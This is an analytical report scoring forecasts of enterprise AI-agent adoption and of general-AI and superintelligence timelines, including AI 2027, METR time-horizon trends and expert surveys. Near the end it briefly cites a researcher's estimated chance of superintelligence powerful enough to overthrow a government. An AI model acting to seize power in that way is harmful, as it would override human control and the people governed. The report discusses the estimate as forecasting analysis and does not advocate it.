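| Agents make 15% of day-to-day work decisions (Gartner) | 2028 | Untestable |
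| AI reduces the workforce at 32% of organisations (McKinsey's respondents) | Mid-2026 | Missed |

Altman's forecast can't be proved wrong as worded, because he said only what "may" happen. Read as a firm prediction, its first half came true in a modest sense, since some companies were using agents in production in 2025. Its second half, a material change in what companies produced, mostly did not come true. In mid-2025, 61% of McKinsey's respondents did not attribute any effect on operating profit to AI of any kind, and most of the others put the effect below 5%. Profit is not the same as output, but a material change in output would probably have affected profit at more companies.

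Deloitte's forecast about pilots was correct but fairly safe. FutureCIO's *Tech leaders see agentic AI as a key enabler of sustainable value* reports an earlier Deloitte survey in which 26% of organisations were already exploring agent development "to a large extent". Deloitte later put the share piloting agents at 38%.

Whether 25% of companies using generative AI deployed agents, as forecast, depends on which survey is used. McKinsey found that 79% of respondents' organisations used generative AI in mid-2025. If every organisation with agents was among them, Deloitte's figure of 11% with agents in production becomes about 14% of generative AI users, well short of the forecast. McKinsey's own figure of 23% becomes 29%, above the forecast. The second half of the forecast, 50% by 2027, is not due yet.

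Gartner's forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would include AI agents has less than a month left, and there seems to be no count of applications to check it against. Digital Applied reports that 80% of enterprise applications released or updated in early 2026 contained an agent, and credits this figure to Gartner. Elsewhere on the same page, the 80% is the share of companies with at least one such application, which is a much easier standard to meet. The page also gives 33% for 2024, but Gartner had put the share of software with agentic AI that year below 1%. A proper count would need a list of applications and a test that separates agents from assistants. Without that test, suppliers could take the total past 40% by renaming assistants as agents, because Gartner had expected most applications to have an assistant by the end of 2025.

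The evidence so far on cancelled projects is mixed. KPMG's 49% offers only limited support for the forecast because it is a share of organisations, not projects, and a company that delays one agent may be running ten others. In a survey of 1,501 IT decision-makers, Jitterbit, which sells automation software, found that only 2.5% of organisations reported a failed AI project or a negative return. This figure covers AI of every kind, and people who chose a system may be reluctant to call it a failure. There is also no public register of agent projects from which to calculate the share cancelled by the end of 2027. If agent washing is as common as Gartner believes, many of the cancelled projects will not have involved real agents.

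The 15% forecast for day-to-day work decisions has no unit of measurement. The category includes both opening an email and approving a factory, and nobody keeps a count of either.

McKinsey's survey respondents made the only forecast on the list that clearly failed. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year. A year later, 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a reduction. The two surveys reached different people, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. In 2026, the share expecting a reduction in the coming year rose to 39%. If that forecast is too high by the same proportion, about 17% will report a reduction in 2027.

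## Expert forecasts of general AI and how they have fared

Forecasts of general AI are harder to score than forecasts of business adoption, because most of the predicted dates are still years away. The dates range from 2027 to 2116, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

### What the dates refer to

Many recent forecasts concern AI that can take over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call this a superhuman AI researcher. It arrives at roughly the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

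The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, not just research. The system must do so on at least 90% of each job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Full automation of work goes further, because it includes physical jobs such as plumbing.

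One person's dates for these events can be more than a decade apart. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, will produce systems more competent than any human expert. But Erdil's median date for full automation, the year by which it has a 50% chance of happening, is 2040. Depending on which figure a reporter quotes, Erdil could come across as alarmed or sceptical.

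The gap is much wider in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Much of this 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, since a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The paper says that full automation also requires economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt.

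### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast is to extend a trend until it reaches a chosen threshold. If an agent's time horizon is H and doubles every D months, it reaches a target length L after

D · log₂(L / H)

months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is about 160 hours, or 3.7 doublings away. The table gives the resulting dates for METR's original doubling time of seven months and for a faster one of four months. The second row assumes that the agent's 80% horizon started at 1.5 hours.

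| Target | Doublings | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 3.7 | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| Working month, 80% success | 6.7 | January 2030 | May 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 7.4 | May 2030 | July 2028 |

In the first row, the choice of doubling time matters most, moving the date by 11 months. METR's November measurement supports the shorter doubling time, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

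*METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicted that the fast pace of progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, and could not keep doing so once it took up much of their computing power. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far.

The forecast depends as much on the target horizon as on the doubling time, and the formula doesn't help choose the target. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, uses time horizons to forecast when AI will reach the level of an "automated coder", at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. He once thought this would require an 80% horizon of three years. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1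 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he lowered the requirement to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change brings the forecast forward by more than six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's August forecast, says it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The project therefore now gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one would then take about 21 months from August 2026 to rise from 1 to 19. This target is easier to justify, but current uplift is harder to measure. The same calculation gives 44 months if current uplift is 1.04,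 Kokotajlo's rough lower bound based on METR's developer trial, and 13 months if it is 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also extrapolates revenue. The leading AI companies were making about $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031, nearly as much as the world economy now produces. The project gives this method some weight, but notes that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

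Most of these trends come from programming or from companies that sell AI. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) instead had experienced workers judge AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at a quality that is just good enough. That would change office work greatly, but a workflow of five such tasks would still fail between 14% and 47% of the time if errors were independent.

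### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), the best-known forecast of this kind, is a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year, though many readers took it as the date they expected. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median at the time of publication was 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later.

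The forecasts have since moved outwards and then back. They refer to different events, so the dates below do not form a single series.

| Published | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
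| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Some news reports presented the January figures as a sudden retreat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their medians had shifted gradually. The August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a pause by governments or companies would not be evidence against them.

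For the November revision, the AI Futures Project simulates a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, instead of extending a trend. Small differences in the loop have large effects. For example, a milestone that is four years away at the old pace of research would be 28 months away if AI made progress 1.7 times as fast and the pace then stayed constant. It would be only 17 months away if the pace started at 1.7 times the old pace and doubled every year.

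Lifland and colleagues derive the figure of 1.7 from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. The figure surprised them because in August even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

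The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate based on it. METR also said it would not be surprised if overall progress were 1.3 times the old rate. When an imprecise measurement contradicts a model this strongly, both may be partly wrong. Keeping only the futures that match 1.7 ignores that possibility, though Lifland and colleagues also used judgement to reach their final forecasts.

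### Whether faster AI research leads to general AI

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, shortened his forecast in the same month. He says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

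Patel's main argument comes from mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems, but in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. He accepts that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions, but thinks AI research needs this less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, while an AI company can profit from a training method that works even if nobody understands it.

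This argument is plausible, but a computer can check a proof far more quickly than a company can test a new way of training models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls the idea that a current system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work "totally wrong", because such models lack basic learning abilities.

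Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how far the feedback loop can go without more computing power or new real-world data. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, better algorithms alone will produce about ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and expects faster research to remove other weaknesses too, such as models' need for large amounts of data to learn something.

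Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings don't help settle this disagreement because they concern the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to a system that can do everything else. That step might require data from hospitals, factories or law firms that research inside an AI company can't supply. This is the best objection to the November forecasts of general AI, but it doesn't apply to the forecasts of automated AI research.

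Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for experiments, which a company has good reason to increase when its researchers become more productive. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up the best models. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to keep the newest models rather than return to GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That figure leaves out earlier gains from AI, but these are unlikely to account for all of the difference.

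Other forecasts from November fall between these positions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development.

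### Surveys and panels

Detailed forecasts of this kind come from a small group of people who know one another's work. Surveys reach more people and usually produce later dates. The 2047 median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before, and the median for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. Such large changes in one year suggest that many respondents had no firm view, and the survey is now three years old.

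In a survey of 475 researchers published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (reported in Voss 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, whose headline about Kokotajlo was out of date when it appeared). The question was about methods rather than dates, although people often cite the 76% as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher who expected AGI by 2030 from a method not yet invented could have given the same answer. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" includes the reasoning models and agents that have appeared since.

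Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. On the same assumption, superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047. When the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the expert forecast passes 50% in about 2057. The panel's agreement could come some time after AGI exists.

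Predictions are earlier on forecasting platforms, where anyone can enter and update them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. In early 2026, prediction markets still pointed to the 2030s.

Surveys have also asked about faster AI research. In a pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report*, experts on AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that six years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace would happen within two years in the near future, a threefold speed-up. Superforecasters gave 8%, or 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The 8% now looks low, because METR said it would not be surprised by a speed-up as high as threefold at Anthropic, although its estimate covers only well-specified tasks at one company.

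### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several forecasts of AI performance were much too slow. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) put the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 60%, less than a year before AI solved one in 2026. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but experts who saw a 40% chance of it not happening by 2040 evidently did not expect it so soon.

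Time horizons have also grown faster than many forecasts predicted. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended METR's trend of time horizons doubling every seven months. It predicted that AI agents would succeed at a full day's work 50% of the time in early 2027. Opus 4.6 reached that level about a year earlier.

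Cotra allowed for the possible acceleration, but not by enough. On 14 January 2026, her median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. The older trend would have given somewhat less than 20. By 5 March, after METR had measured Opus 4.6, she thought 24 was much too low and guessed more than 100. METR's November result of about a working week is at the top of her January range. If horizons have kept doubling every 3.6 months since GPT-6 Astra came out in September, they will reach about 85 hours by the end of December, a little below her March guess.

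The expert panel made a similar mistake in the spring. Its median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and METR's November result suggests the best models may already be close to that.

Some forecasts overestimated progress. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Forecasters in a separate survey predicted 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 81%. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. By August 2026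 the project had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%, partly because it had changed which predictions it counted.

*AI 2027* was partly right about effects outside benchmarks. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than forecast. The scenario correctly described personal agents that struggled to attract users. It overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had set the effect too high at the start. They forecast the benchmark well, with 80% time horizons growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the model they used in 2025, but misjudged how useful agents with those scores would be to researchers. Deployment forecasts have had the same problem, as better models did not bring the workforce cuts that many managers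 expected.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. It explains that Lifland and Erdil differ less over how quickly scores will rise than over how much the scores indicate about progress towards general AI. Better benchmark forecasts would therefore not settle when general AI will arrive, since two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about the arrival date.

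Some of the forecasts for 2027 will be easier to check because anyone can test them. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. A superhuman AI researcher will be harder to confirm, because the definition depends on which of two research teams a company would prefer, and no company is likely to have to choose.
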